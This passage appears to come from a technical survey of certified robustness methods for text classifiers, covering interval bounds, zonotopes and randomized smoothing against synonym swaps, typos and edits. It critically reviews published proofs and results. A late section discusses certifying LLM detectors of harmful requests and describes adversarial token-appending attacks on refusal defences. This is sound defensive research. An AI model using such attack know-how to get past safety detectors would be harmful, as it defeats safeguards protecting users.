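The robust accuracy of the IBP-trained CNN on these 1,000 reviews is between 74.2% and 75.0%. For the CNN trained with data augmentation, it could be anywhere from 0.3% to 35.2%. Augmentation with four random copies of each review covers almost none of its variants, and for most reviews the attack found a variant that the model misclassified.

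Robust training with IBP lowered the CNN's clean accuracy to 81%, from 89% with ordinary training. The IBP-trained network reached only 86% on the reviews it was trained on, and making it deeper or wider did not help. Jia and colleagues suggest that better optimization or tighter bounds might help.

They also tested on SNLI, where the classifier must decide whether the first sentence of a pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The attacker may change only the second sentence. A simple network that adds up word vectors reached 72.7% certified accuracy and 75.0% attack accuracy, while its clean accuracy fell from 83% to 79%. A network with attention reached 72.4% certified accuracy. Data augmentation did much better here than on IMDB, because the sentences are shorter than film reviews and randomly altered copies cover more of the possible changes. It gave the simple network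 68.5% attack accuracy, but only 7.7% certified accuracy.

The attack often had to change many words before the ordinary CNN's label switched, but against the IBP-trained CNN it either succeeded after a couple of changes or failed.

### Results for typos

Huang, Stanforth and colleagues compared IBP with adversarial training, which searches for a harmful variant of each training text and trains the network on it. Their perturbation sets were small enough to check every variant, so they could measure robust accuracy exactly. They used film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) and news articles from AG News.

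| Test and allowed edits | Training | Clean accuracy | Attack accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, up to 3 typos | adversarial | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| SST, up to 3 typos | IBP | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| SST, up to 3 synonyms | adversarial | 85.0% | 76.8% | 74.6% |
| SST, up to 3 synonyms | IBP | 81.7% | 77.2% | 76.5% |
| AG News, up to 2 typos | adversarial | 90.5% | 85.5% | 81.6% |
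| AG News, up to 2 typos | IBP | 87.6% | 87.1% | 87.1% |

IBP training lowered clean accuracy by 3 to 5 points compared with adversarial training. It raised robust accuracy by 47 points for typos in SST but by only 2 points for synonyms. The synonym rule allows far fewer variants, so a search is less likely to miss the harmful ones. Adversarial training seems adequate when there are few variants, but its attack accuracy is a poor estimate of robust accuracy when there are many.

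The robust accuracies come from checking every variant, not from certificates. For the typo model, IBP certified a share of sentences comparable to the robust accuracy, with only two passes through the network per certificate.

The choice of embeddings matters too. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues repeated the synonym tests with counter-fitted vectors, which place synonyms closer together and so shrink the simplex. IBP could then certify up to 33.2% more examples, with the largest gain for an ordinarily trained network and one swap.

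### Why the bounds loosen with depth

Both groups used networks with only a few layers. Intervals lose information at every layer because they do not record how two quantities vary together. For example, a layer might turn x₁ and x₂ into their sum and difference. If both inputs lie in [0, 1], the sum lies in [0, 2] and the difference in [−1, 1]. If a second layer adds these outputs, the true result is (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁, which lies in [0, 2]. Interval arithmetic gives [−1, 3], which is twice as wide, because it does not account for both outputs depending on x₂.

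Each further pair of such layers doubles the interval's width relative to the true range, so after 20 layers the interval is 1,024 times as wide as the true range. IBP training steers a network towards weights that cause less of this widening, but that limits what the network can compute and may explain part of the loss in clean accuracy.

LSTMs have this problem even with one layer, because the state passes through the same calculation once per word. A 200-word review takes 200 steps, each of which can widen the intervals. This is one likely reason the LSTM of Jia and colleagues has a certified accuracy 11 points below the CNN's. *STR-Cert* (2024) describes the same effect in networks that read text in images. For those that used an LSTM to produce the letters in order, precision fell as the text got longer. A transformer, which processed all positions in parallel, did not have this problem.

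### Limits that depend on the input

A tighter approach bounds each quantity by linear functions of the inputs instead of two fixed numbers. In the sum-and-difference example, it keeps x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ as formulas, so their sum is exactly 2x₁. Affine layers then add no error, but other operations still do. For a ReLU whose input x lies in [−1, 2], the line 2(x + 1)/3 is an upper bound and 0 is a lower bound. The upper bound equals the true output only at x = −1 and x = 2.

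LSTMs are harder to bound because they multiply quantities that all depend on the text. Goyal and colleagues describe POPQORN, a tool that bounds these products from above and below with planes. Its certificates cover all points within some distance of a text's embeddings, including points that don't correspond to any word.

La Malfa, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation*, used POPQORN for LSTMs and a similar tool for CNNs to find the largest distance at which they could prove that the label stays the same. For some IMDB reviews and a three-layer CNN, this distance was larger than the whole embedding space, so an attacker could replace a given word with any other word without changing the label. This is reasonable if the rest of the review makes the sentiment clear, but it could also mean that the network ignores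 a word that matters.

### Deletions, duplications and other programmed edits

A box for each position cannot handle deletions well. If an attacker deletes "to" from "to the movie", the word "movie" moves from position 3 to position 2. The box at position 2 then has to contain both "the" and "movie", and further deletions add more unrelated words.

Zhang, Albarghouthi and D’Antoni (2021), in *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs*, solve this problem for edits that a user describes in a small program. Each transformation has a rule for finding pieces of text, a list of possible replacements and a limit on how often it can apply. One transformation might delete up to two stop words (common words such as "the" or "to"), and another might replace up to two words with synonyms. The notation comes from *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract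 Training*, which also covers insertions and swaps of neighbouring units.

An LSTM reads from left to right, so variants with the same beginning share the same state up to the point where they differ. Their method uses this to fill in a table of intervals for the LSTM's state, indexed by the number of original words processed, the length of the altered text so far and the edits used. For example, if the method has processed "to the" and used one deletion, the remaining word is "to" or "the", and the table already holds the state from which each possibility continues.

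The method then merges the possibilities. If a number in the state lies in [1, 2] in the first case and [10, 12] in the second, its merged interval is [1, 12]. This loses some precision because the interval includes values that neither case can produce. But the number of steps grows only in proportion to the length of the text, while the number of variants grows much faster.

Zhang and colleagues trained LSTMs on SST2, a two-label version of the sentiment treebank, and checked robust accuracy by trying every variant.

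| Allowed edits (up to two of each) | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete stop words, swap synonyms | 82.5% | 72.5% | 77.0% |
| Duplicate words, swap synonyms | 80.2% | 55.4% | 64.0% |
| Delete stop words, duplicate words | 82.6% | 69.4% | 74.6% |

An ordinarily trained LSTM labelled "this is pretty dicey material" negative, but labelled it positive after "is" was replaced with "becomes" and both "pretty" and the final full stop were duplicated. Zhang and colleagues raised the maximum number of duplications and synonym swaps from one of each to five of each without retraining the network. Certified accuracy fell from 63.7% to 41.7%, while the largest perturbation set grew to about 10¹⁰ texts.

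They also compared three ways of training a bidirectional LSTM on IMDB. The table shows results for up to two synonym swaps. They computed all certificates with their own method. ASCC is a form of adversarial training that searches among weighted averages of synonym embeddings.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues, for unlimited swaps | 76.8% | 64.8% | 68.3% |
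| Zhang and colleagues, for two swaps | 86.3% | 71.0% | 78.2% |
| ASCC | 82.8% | 0.0% | 80.8% |

The network trained with ASCC was the most robust of the three, but the method could not certify it on any review. Certified accuracy therefore depends on both how robust a network is and how well it suits the proof method.

POPQORN computes tighter bounds than the interval method but takes much longer, at 12.7 minutes per sentence compared with 0.17 seconds. On 100 sentences with up to three swaps, POPQORN certified 28% for an ordinarily trained LSTM, while the interval method certified 5%. On a network trained with interval bounds, the interval method certified 67% and POPQORN 22%, though POPQORN crashed on 45% of those sentences. Tighter bounds help most with networks that were not trained for certification, but their slower speed is a drawback in training, which needs new bounds at every step.

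### Growth bounds

Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, limit how quickly a network's outputs can change. Their growth-bound matrix M has an entry Mᵢⱼ for each output i and input coordinate j, which is at least as large as the steepest slope of that output along that coordinate. If x and x′ are the embeddings of the original and altered texts, then

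|Fᵢ(x′) − Fᵢ(x)| ≤ Σ Mᵢⱼ |x′ⱼ − xⱼ|.

If the predicted label's lead over every other label is larger than these possible changes, no allowed swap can alter the label. In the earlier example with the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), both slopes are 1 and both coordinates change by 1, so the score could fall by 2, from +0.5 to −1.5. This bound is looser than the −0.5 from the box because the inequality does not account for one coordinate rising while the other falls.

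Bouri and Saoud use the matrix mainly in training, where they add the sum of its entries to the loss. For a bidirectional LSTM, one pass through the IMDB training data took 25 seconds with this method and 4 minutes 53 seconds with IBP. A CNN trained with this method had a clean accuracy of 90.2%, compared with 81.7% for one trained with IBP.

The paper describes a CNN's 84.3% on IMDB as certified robust accuracy, but the results table lists it as accuracy under one attack. Under another attack, the same CNN scored 76.3%, close to the IBP-trained CNN's 75.9%. The main results omit the share of texts that the inequality certifies, so they can't be compared with Jia and colleagues' certified accuracies.

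S-GBT (Bouri et al., 2026) also limits the second derivatives, which measure how quickly the slopes change. Its bound adds a second-derivative term to the sum above. The sum is already a valid limit without this term, because M covers the steepest slope anywhere, so adding the term makes the guaranteed range wider for any given network. Any benefit from the published bound must therefore come from its effect on training. A second-order bound could be tighter if it started from the actual slopes at x instead of the steepest ones.

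That benefit is hard to see in the results. The networks are small, with LSTM states of 64 numbers or 128 convolutional filters for each of three widths. The paper reports a gain of 23.4 points over growth-bound matrices on Yahoo! Answers, from 67.3% to 90.7%. But the 67.3% appears to be a share of all sampled texts. If so, the comparable figure for S-GBT is the 57% calculated earlier, which is lower than the older method's.

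### Transformers

Transformers process a text through a stack of blocks. In each block, self-attention computes a dot product for every pair of words, then uses softmax to turn the results into weights for mixing information between words. Each dot product multiplies numbers that depend on one word by numbers that depend on another, and an attacker may be able to change both.

Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, build on linear limits that Shi and colleagues proposed for these products in 2020. Let q lie between q_L and q_U, and k between k_L and k_U. Neither q − q_L nor k − k_L can be negative, so their product cannot be negative either. Multiplying out gives a lower limit:

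qk ≥ k_L q + q_L k − q_L k_L.

The same reasoning with q − q_L and k_U − k gives an upper limit:

qk ≤ k_U q + q_L k − q_L k_U.

Both limits are planes, so the method can carry them through the following layers like other linear functions. But a plane fits the curved surface of the product better in some places than in others. If q and k both lie in [0, 1], the lower limit is 0 everywhere, although the product reaches 1 when both are 1. Starting from the opposite corner gives another valid lower limit, q + k − 1, which is exact when both are 1 but too low when both are 0.

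Using the better of the two limits at each point would give a tighter bound, but that bound would no longer be a plane. Liu and colleagues express the choice through ReLU, since the smaller of A and B equals A − ReLU(A − B), which lets them use existing methods for finding good linear limits on ReLU. They tested ten transformer models for sentiment analysis, including TinyBERT, a compressed version of BERT. In most of the 1,400 verification tasks, their limits were tighter than those of Shi and colleagues. They still describe transformer verification as at "a very early stage".

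Zonotopes are another way to track how quantities vary together. A zonotope represents each quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared variables, each between −1 and 1. In the two-word example, the embeddings can take the form (0.5 + 0.5e, 0.5 − 0.5e), with e between −1 and 1. Adding the coordinates cancels e, so the score is exactly +0.5 and the text has a certificate.

Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021), in *Fast and precise certification of transformers*, developed a zonotope method called DeepT. Its average certified radii, measured in embedding space, were 28 times larger than those of the best earlier method. It was also the first to certify transformers on long sequences against synonym substitutions at every word. Checking every variant of those sequences would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long as certifying them, which is still feasible, unlike checking the 10³¹ variants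 of a typical IMDB review.

Chen, Ladner and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models That Walk the Talk*, used zonotopes to test whether replacing gendered words could change a prediction. They first trained the embeddings to place words such as "male" and "female" very close together. For each sentence, they searched for the largest box around the word embeddings in which they could prove that the label stayed the same. They certified the sentence if this box contained the related words. They tested 50 sentences on each of two classifiers, one that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year and one that detects toxic comments.

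| Task | Transformer blocks | Clean accuracy | Sentences with a certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 8 | 88% | 90% |
| Income | 10 | 88% | 12% |
| Toxic comments | 3 | 95% | 50% |

The last column gives the certificate ratio, which can exceed the certified accuracy. Adding two blocks left the income model's clean accuracy unchanged but cut the ratio from 90% to 12%. Chen and colleagues could not tell how much of this drop came from looser bounds and how much from actual sensitivity to gendered words.

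They suggest that a certified toxic-comment classifier would also catch respelled insults, but the certificate covers a respelling only if its embedding lies inside the box. A tokenizer may also split an unusual spelling into several tokens, and boxes around the original tokens do not allow the number of vectors to change.

Chen and colleagues left BERT out of their tests because verifying it was intractable. The standard version of BERT has 12 blocks and represents each token with 768 numbers, so it is small compared with current language models.

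## Randomized smoothing over word substitutions

Randomized smoothing needs only the labels a network returns, whereas interval bounds and zonotopes need a rule for every operation inside the network. The proof does not depend on the network's size or design, though both affect how long each run takes.

### From a majority vote to a certificate

A smoothed classifier g applies a base classifier f to randomly altered copies of a text x and returns the most common label. Let p_c(x) be the probability that f assigns label c to a randomly altered copy of x.

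If an attacker changes x to x′, the vote takes place among copies of x′ instead. Many of these may also be copies of x, and f gives them the same label as before. Suppose each text has 100 equally likely copies, and the two texts share 90 of them. If 75 copies of x are positive and 25 are negative, then in the worst case the ten lost copies were all positive and the ten new ones are all negative. The vote is then 65 to 35, and the label stays positive. If the vote on x had been 58 to 42, it could have become 48 to 52, which would change the label to negative.

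If at most a share δ of the copies changes, the leading label loses at most δ of the vote and any rival gains at most δ. The predicted label therefore stays the same if its lead exceeds 2δ. To certify the prediction, this bound must hold for every text in the perturbation set. The value of δ depends only on the random procedure, which the designer chooses.

### SAFER's certificate

Ye and colleagues apply this idea to synonym swaps. Their method, SAFER, gives each word w two lists. The synonym set S(w) contains the words an attacker may use in place of w, and the perturbation list P(w) contains the words from which the smoothing procedure samples. To make a random copy of the text, the procedure independently replaces every word with one drawn uniformly at random from its perturbation list.

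Suppose an attacker replaces "good" with "great". The procedure then draws from P(great) at that position instead of P(good). If both lists have 100 words and 98 words are on both, their overlap is 0.98. The attacker can choose the synonym with the smallest overlap, so the relevant quantity for each word is

q(w) = the smallest value of |P(w) ∩ P(w′)| / |P(w)|, over all w′ in S(w).

The proof requires a word and its synonyms to have lists of equal length, which makes every copy of x exactly as likely as every copy of x′. Since the procedure draws each word independently, the share of copies that x and x′ have in common is the product of the overlaps. For a text of L words this gives

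δ = 1 − q₁ × q₂ × … × q_L,

and the text has a certificate if p_A − p_B > 2δ, where A is the leading label and B the runner-up. If the attacker may change only R words, the product runs over the R smallest overlaps.

If a text has ten replaceable words, each with an overlap of 0.98, the product is 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.817, so δ is about 0.183 and the lead must exceed about 0.366. With two labels, the leading one needs more than 68.3% of the vote.

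The requirement rises quickly with length. At an overlap of 0.98, 35 replaceable words push δ above one half, and certification is then impossible because the lead in the vote cannot exceed 1. A review with 100 replaceable words needs an average overlap of more than 0.993. SAFER can therefore certify long reviews against swaps at every position only if most of their words have an overlap at or very near 1.

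Ye and colleagues prove that the bound is the best possible for a method that uses only the vote shares on x. For any such shares, some base classifier's vote on an allowed x′ is exactly as bad as the formula permits. A trained network is unlikely to be that classifier, so a text can fail the test even if it is robust.

### Estimating the vote

SAFER estimates the vote from a sample of n copies. A standard inequality limits how far the sample can mislead. With k labels and a permitted error rate α, the test subtracts

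2 √( (ln(1/α) + ln k) / 2n )

from the observed lead. Ye and colleagues use n = 5,000 and α = 0.01, which makes this allowance about 0.046 for two labels. In the ten-word example the observed lead must therefore exceed about 0.412, so at least 3,530 of the 5,000 copies must have the leading label.

The error rate applies to each text separately. Ye and colleagues tested 1,250 IMDB reviews, which took 6.25 million runs of the base classifier.

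### Words that the smoothed classifier cannot tell apart

Ye and colleagues group words that are connected by a chain of synonyms. A word's perturbation list consists of the K members of its group most similar to it. If the group has fewer than K members, the list is the whole group, so synonyms in that group have identical lists and an overlap of 1. Synonyms always belong to the same group, so their lists have equal length, as the proof requires.

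In a group with fewer than K members, every word has the same perturbation list, so all overlaps are 1 and swaps within the group add nothing to δ. However, the smoothed classifier also cannot distinguish between words in the group. Two texts that differ only by such swaps have the same distribution of random copies, so they get the same vote for any f.

This is close to the idea of giving linked words one shared embedding, which Jia and colleagues rejected because it would have merged "good" with "bad". SAFER limits the damage with K. In a large group, each word samples only from its own K nearest members, so distant members can have quite different lists. Raising K makes more groups fall under the limit and extends the remaining lists to less similar words. The results for a convolutional network on IMDB show the effect:

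| K | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.47% | 65.58% | 22.89 |
| 50 | 88.48% | 77.32% | 11.16 |
| 100 | 88.09% | 81.16% | 6.93 |
| 250 | 84.83% | 79.98% | 4.85 |
| 1,000 | 67.54% | 65.13% | 2.41 |

At K = 1,000, almost every correctly labelled review has a certificate, but the classifier loses so much information that it mislabels a third of all reviews.

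With K = 100, SAFER reached a certified accuracy of 87.35% on IMDB using BERT. An ordinary BERT classifier had a clean accuracy of 91% in the same setup, and TextFooler cut it to 20.1%. Ye and colleagues trained only BERT's top layer, using randomly altered copies of the reviews so that the training text resembled the text the base classifier would label during smoothing. A character-level network reached 82.03%. Certified accuracy was much lower on Amazon reviews with five labels, at 24.92% for SAFER and 14.00% for IBP. A classifier that always gave the same answer would score 20% if the five labels were equally common.

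### Noise after an encoder

Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022) criticize SAFER's linked groups in *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*. They argue that the chains connect many words with unrelated meanings, which makes it harder for the classifier to separate the labels. In their comparison, SAFER's clean accuracy fell from 96% to 82% as they increased the noise to gain robustness.

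Their own method, CISS, adds the noise at a later stage. A shallow convolutional network, the encoder, first turns the text into a vector. IBP computes a box that contains this vector for every allowed combination of synonyms, and the distance from the original vector to the farthest corner of the box is the most an attacker can move it. CISS then adds random noise to the vector many times, and BERT labels each noisy version. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. For such noise, a known result says that if the leading label has a share p_A above one half, the label is constant for all shifts of the vector up to

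R = σ Φ⁻¹(p_A),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations. With σ = 1 and a share of 97.5%, R is 1.96. The text has a certificate if the box reaches no farther than R.

This split suits both methods because IBP handles only a few layers, where its intervals are still narrow, and smoothing handles the deep network. Training penalizes the encoder whenever the box extends beyond R. Zhao and colleagues justify the noise with an argument about cause and effect in language, but the certificate follows from the two distances alone.

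CISS reached a certified accuracy of 90.58% on Yelp reviews and 76.45% on IMDB. SAFER reached 80.63% and 69.20% in the same comparison. The paper lists the same two figures as SAFER's accuracy under an actual attack. Separate measurements would be unlikely to match exactly on both datasets, so SAFER's attack accuracies are best disregarded.

### Certified scores from different setups

CISS's 76.45% on IMDB is lower than the 87.35% that Ye and colleagues report for SAFER, but CISS did better when Zhao and colleagues tested both. All three papers include the IBP-trained convolutional network of Jia and colleagues, and its results vary greatly with the setup. All the figures below are certified accuracies on IMDB.

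| Who ran the test | IBP (CNN) | SAFER (BERT) | CISS (BERT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | 74.2% | | |
| Ye and colleagues | 79.74% | 87.35% | |
| Zhao and colleagues | 68.60% | 69.20% | 76.45% |

Results for the same method vary between groups by 11 points for IBP and 18 for SAFER, which is more than most of the differences between methods. The main reason is probably that the groups use different perturbation sets. Ye and colleagues use a similarity threshold instead of Jia and colleagues' filtered lists of neighbours. Zhao and colleagues use Jia and colleagues' table of neighbours without the language-model filter, so an attacker has more options at many positions. The three groups also use different test samples, and Zhao and colleagues require 99.9% confidence where Ye and colleagues require 99%.

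Certified accuracy is meaningful only for a given perturbation set, so these numbers can be compared within a row but not between rows. In Ye and colleagues' setup, SAFER leads IBP by only 1.4 points when both use a convolutional network. Most of its 7.6-point lead in the table comes from using BERT, which IBP cannot certify.

### Masking words instead of replacing them

A smoothing procedure can also hide words. RanMASK, a method by Zeng and colleagues, keeps a random selection of s of a text's n words and replaces the others with a mask, a placeholder that carries no information. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CertMoE*, set out the argument behind it. If an attacker changes d words and the masks happen to cover all of them, the masked copies of the original and the altered text are identical. The share of copies in which at least one changed word stays visible is

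δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s),

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words out of n. As before, the label is constant if the lead exceeds 2δ.

For a 20-word sentence with two words left visible, one changed word gives δ = 0.1, so the lead must exceed 0.2. Two changed words require a lead of about 0.39, and five require about 0.89. Six changed words cannot be certified, because δ then exceeds 0.5 and the lead would have to exceed 1. The base classifier must predict the label from only two of the twenty words, which is possible for the topic of a news article but often not for the sentiment of a sentence.

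Masking needs no synonym list, because the classifier never sees the hidden words. The certificate therefore covers every possible replacement at up to d positions, including "bad" for "good". This makes it stronger than SAFER's at each position, but it covers far fewer positions. Allowing every replacement also lowers the largest radius that can be certified. If replacing one word reverses the sentiment, a classifier that is right on both versions has a radius of 0.

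### Reordering, insertion and deletion

*Text-CRS* extends smoothing to four operations on words and uses a different kind of noise for each. It represents a text as two tables, one of word embeddings and one of word positions, and pads or cuts every text to a fixed length.

For synonym swaps, the noise favours close synonyms over distant ones. The guarantee holds as long as the attacker's total number of steps down the ranked synonym lists stays within the certified radius. If the leading label has 95% of the vote, the runner-up has 5%, and the noise parameter ε is 0.1, the radius is about 23 steps. The guarantee then covers replacing 23 words with their nearest synonyms, or four words with their fifth-nearest. The calculation treats a word's synonyms as evenly spaced points on a line, so swapping "good" for "excellent" shifts the noise by one step. Real synonym lists need not have this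 structure, because the words nearest to "excellent" may be far from "good".

For reordering, the procedure shuffles words within groups of λ positions. The radius is

λ (p_A − p_B),

measured as the total distance that all words move. With λ = 20 and vote shares of 90% and 10%, it is 16. Swapping two neighbouring words moves each by one place, so this covers eight separate swaps. Moving "honestly" from the front to the end of "Honestly a great film" costs six, since "honestly" moves three places and each of the other words moves one.

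An inserted word can be any word, so *Text-CRS* adds normally distributed noise to all the embeddings and shuffles the whole text. For deletions, it blanks out random words. The paper reports an average certified accuracy of 81.7% for two networks and three datasets against five attacks. Certified accuracy as defined earlier does not depend on any attack, so this average is not comparable to the scores in the table above. Methods based on random deletion handle insertions and deletions more directly, by bounding the edit distance.

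### Filling in the masks for a large language model

Large language models can classify texts without special training, but their training rarely includes texts made up mostly of masks. SelfDenoise, by Ji and colleagues, has the model fill in the masked words before it assigns a label. The proof still holds, provided the filling-in uses only the masked text, because the two steps then form a single base classifier that gives identical results on identical masked copies.

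In *CluCERT*'s version of this procedure, a language model first ranks the words by importance and drops the less important ones. The method then replaces words at random positions in the shortened text with synonyms from WordNet and from lists of words with nearby embeddings. It turns each altered copy into a sentence embedding, groups the copies into clusters of similar meaning, and keeps only the largest cluster. GPT-3.5 labels the remaining copies. The table gives the average radius, in words, that the paper reports for SST-2, AG News and GSM8K, a collection of mathematical word problems. All methods received the shortened texts.

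| Method | SST-2 | AG News | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| SelfDenoise | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
| *CluCERT* without clustering | 1.51 | 3.38 | 1.05 |
| *CluCERT* | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

Discarding copies invalidates the guarantee, because the theorem limits how far the vote among all copies can move, while the algorithm applies that limit to the vote within the largest cluster. Suppose 1,000 copies of x split 600 to 400 in favour of positive, and one allowed change can replace 15% of them. The lead among all copies is 0.2, below the required 0.3, so the theorem does not certify x. But if the largest cluster holds 500 of these copies, 450 of them positive, the lead within the cluster is 0.8, and the algorithm issues a certificate.

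That certificate can be false. For example, a second cluster might hold 400 copies, 350 of them negative. An allowed change could remove 150 positive copies from the first cluster and add 150 negative ones to the second. The second cluster would then be the largest, with 550 copies, 500 of them negative, so the label would change to negative with or without the filter.

The paper's theorem on clustering shows that the computed radius grows if filtering raises the leading label's share and lowers the others, but it does not show that the larger radius is valid. A filter would be harmless if it judged each copy without using the original text or the other copies, and if rejected copies still counted in the total. It would then be part of the base classifier, with "rejected" as an extra label.

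The synonyms cause a separate problem. According to the proof, two texts have the same copy whenever the random procedure replaces all the words in which they differ. This is true with masks, but *CluCERT* replaces a word with one of its own synonyms, so a text with "bad" where the original has "good" gets different fill-ins. The bound also includes a constant for the worst case over all altered texts, which the paper approximates by the vote share on the original. The radius applies to the shortened text, but a change to the full text could alter which words the language model keeps.

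The GSM8K result shows that the paper's published radii are not certified radii. The paper defines its radius by Hamming distance, so a radius of 1 covers every replacement of a single word, including one number by another. A model with a valid certificate of this kind would have to give the same answer to a math problem when "three apples" becomes "five apples". The published radii only estimate stability under synonym swaps.

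### Certificates that attacks have broken

*CertMoE* tests whether attacks can break certificates. Wang and colleagues studied mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. They computed RanMASK certificates for 100 SST-2 sentences on each of three such models, then ran three attacks that stayed within each certified radius.

| Model | Certified, RanMASK | Broken, RanMASK | Certified, *CertMoE* | Broken, *CertMoE* |
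|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 94% | 33.0% | 64% | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 89% | 39.3% | 44% | 9.1% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 94% | 36.2% | 38% | 0% |

The "certified" columns give the share of all sentences that received a certificate, and the "broken" columns give the share of those certificates for which an attack found a counterexample. RanMASK's certificates failed far more often than the permitted error rate of 10%.

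Wang and colleagues blame the router, because a changed word can send tokens to different experts and so change which function the model computes. But the smoothing proof holds for any function f from texts to labels, including a model with a router. The masking rate is a simpler explanation. The tests masked only 20% of the words, so a changed word stayed visible in about 80% of the copies, and the vote on the original text does not limit how the model labels those copies after the change. At this rate, the formula for δ cannot certify even one changed word. The certificates relied on an estimated constant that lowers the required lead. One of them covered the sentence "is this progress?", whose label changed when "breakthrough" replaced "progress". Tests on a model without a router would help separate the two explanations, but Wang and colleagues tested only mixture-of-experts models.

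*CertMoE* adds a step before the vote. For each layer, it selects a pool of experts and tries to prove that no allowed change makes the router choose an expert outside the pool. It then certifies the label of a reduced model that contains only the pools. This step withheld many bad certificates, but it works more like a filter tuned on separate data than a proof, because a valid proof would keep the failure rate below 10% for any pool. On Qwen1.5-MoE, attacks broke 6.3% of the certificates when the pool held a fifth of the experts and 44.9% when it held two fifths, which is worse than RanMASK alone.

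### Certifying a detector of harmful requests

*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) certifies language models that act as safety detectors, which label requests as harmful or safe. Smoothing makes random copies of a request by masking each token independently with probability β, and the detector scores each copy from 0 (safe) to 1 (harmful). The smoothed detector labels the request harmful if the average score is at least a threshold τ. The certificate covers only harmful requests and guarantees that changing up to d tokens cannot make the smoothed detector label them safe.

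All d changed tokens are hidden in a share βᵈ of the copies. If p_A is the average score of the original request, the score after the change is at least

p_A − (1 − βᵈ).

With β = 0.1, the masks hide one changed token in only 10% of the copies, so the guaranteed score is at most 0.1. For two tokens it is at most 0.01, and for four at most 0.0001. A majority vote therefore could not certify robustness to even one changed token. Chen and colleagues instead set τ to 0.000046, so the detector flags a request as harmful if about one copy in 22,000 looks harmful. This threshold permits a radius of up to four tokens.

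Chen and colleagues tested 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test collection. GPT-4o reached an average radius of 2.00 tokens with masks and 2.02 when the procedure inserted random tokens instead. Llama-3-8B reached 1.82 and 1.54. When they raised the threshold τ to 0.1 or 0.5 in representative cases, the average radius fell to zero. They chose the low threshold by trying the detector on harmless requests from another collection, but they have no independent estimate of how often it would block ordinary users.

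Such small probabilities also demand many samples. Even if every copy of a request looks harmful, certifying four tokens at 99% confidence takes about 85,000 copies. Chen and colleagues used a million per request. The methods differ widely in this cost:

| Method | Base model | Copies per text | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK, as run by Wang and colleagues | mixture-of-experts models | 600 | 90% |
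| *CluCERT* | GPT-3.5 | 1,000 | 95% |
| *CertMoE* | mixture-of-experts models | 1,200 | 90% |
| SAFER | CNN, BERT | 5,000 | 99% |
| CISS | BERT | 30,050 | 99.9% |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-4o and others | 1,000,000 | 99% |

These defences would look much better if they were judged only by attacks. Chen and colleagues let an attacker with full access to the system append 20 tokens to a request. Models with non-random defences still refused at most 2% of requests, while those with random masking or replacement still refused 80% to 88%. But 20 tokens are enough to turn a harmful request into a harmless one, for instance by asking the model to explain why it should refuse. Chen and colleagues conclude that randomness mostly hinders the search for a successful attack, so the high accuracy under attack is a very loose upper bound on robustness.

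They also estimated the largest radius within which the correct label stays the same. For each request, they counted the fewest tokens whose removal would make it harmless, and subtracted one. The average was 2.12, only slightly above GPT-4o's certified 2.02. For these short requests, a better proof could increase the certified radius only slightly before the detector would have to label harmless texts as harmful.

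Longer requests raise the estimated limit, which reached 14.60 tokens when Chen and colleagues repeated each request five times. With β raised to 0.25, however, Llama-3-8B's certified radius rose only to 6.84. Most of this gap comes from the formula, which caps the radius at seven because 0.25⁸ is smaller than τ. A higher β would raise that cap but hide more of the request. As β approaches 1, almost the entire request is hidden and the certified radius falls towards zero.

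## Certificates for insertions, deletions and typos

Masking and synonym sampling, like boxes around each position, compare an original text with an altered one position by position, so they cannot handle edits that shift the words. If an attacker adds "Honestly" to the front of a 200-word review, every original word moves one place and nearly every position holds a different word, so even a certificate for 100 substitutions does not cover this edit.

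*Text-CRS* combines noise with reordering and is meant to cover such edits, but *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) shows that the *Text-CRS* guarantee for deletions is usually empty. Suppose a text fills all n positions and the attacker deletes the first word. The other n − 1 words each move one place forward, and the blank moves n − 1 places to the end, so the total movement is 2(n − 1). The reordering radius is at most n, even with a unanimous vote. For 200 words, the deletion needs a radius of 398, but the limit is 200. A text followed by a lot of padding could still get a certificate, because the blank only has to move to the end of the words.

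### Boxes that contain every text

Interval bounds also have a problem when any one character may be replaced by any other. The box at each position must contain the embeddings of the whole alphabet, since that position might be the one that changes. The boxes therefore allow every position to change at once. A 40-character sentence with an alphabet of 27 symbols has 1,040 variants with one replaced character, but the boxes contain all 27⁴⁰ texts of that length, about 2 × 10⁵⁷. IBP can certify the sentence only if the classifier gives all of these texts the same label.

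For keyboard typos, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues avoided this by enlarging a shape built from the one-edit variants. Their method assumes that the effects of edits at different positions add up, an assumption that fails when an insertion shifts everything after it. Abad Rocamora and colleagues adapted the method for a single edit of any kind. They ran every variant through the network up to the layer that combines all positions, then drew a box around the results. An AG News article has up to 85,686 such variants. The procedure took 31.5 seconds per article, slightly longer than the 29.1 seconds needed to check every variant exactly.

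### Random deletion

*RS-Del*, by Huang and colleagues, uses randomized smoothing but makes its random copies in a different way, by deleting each unit of the text independently with probability p and closing the gaps.

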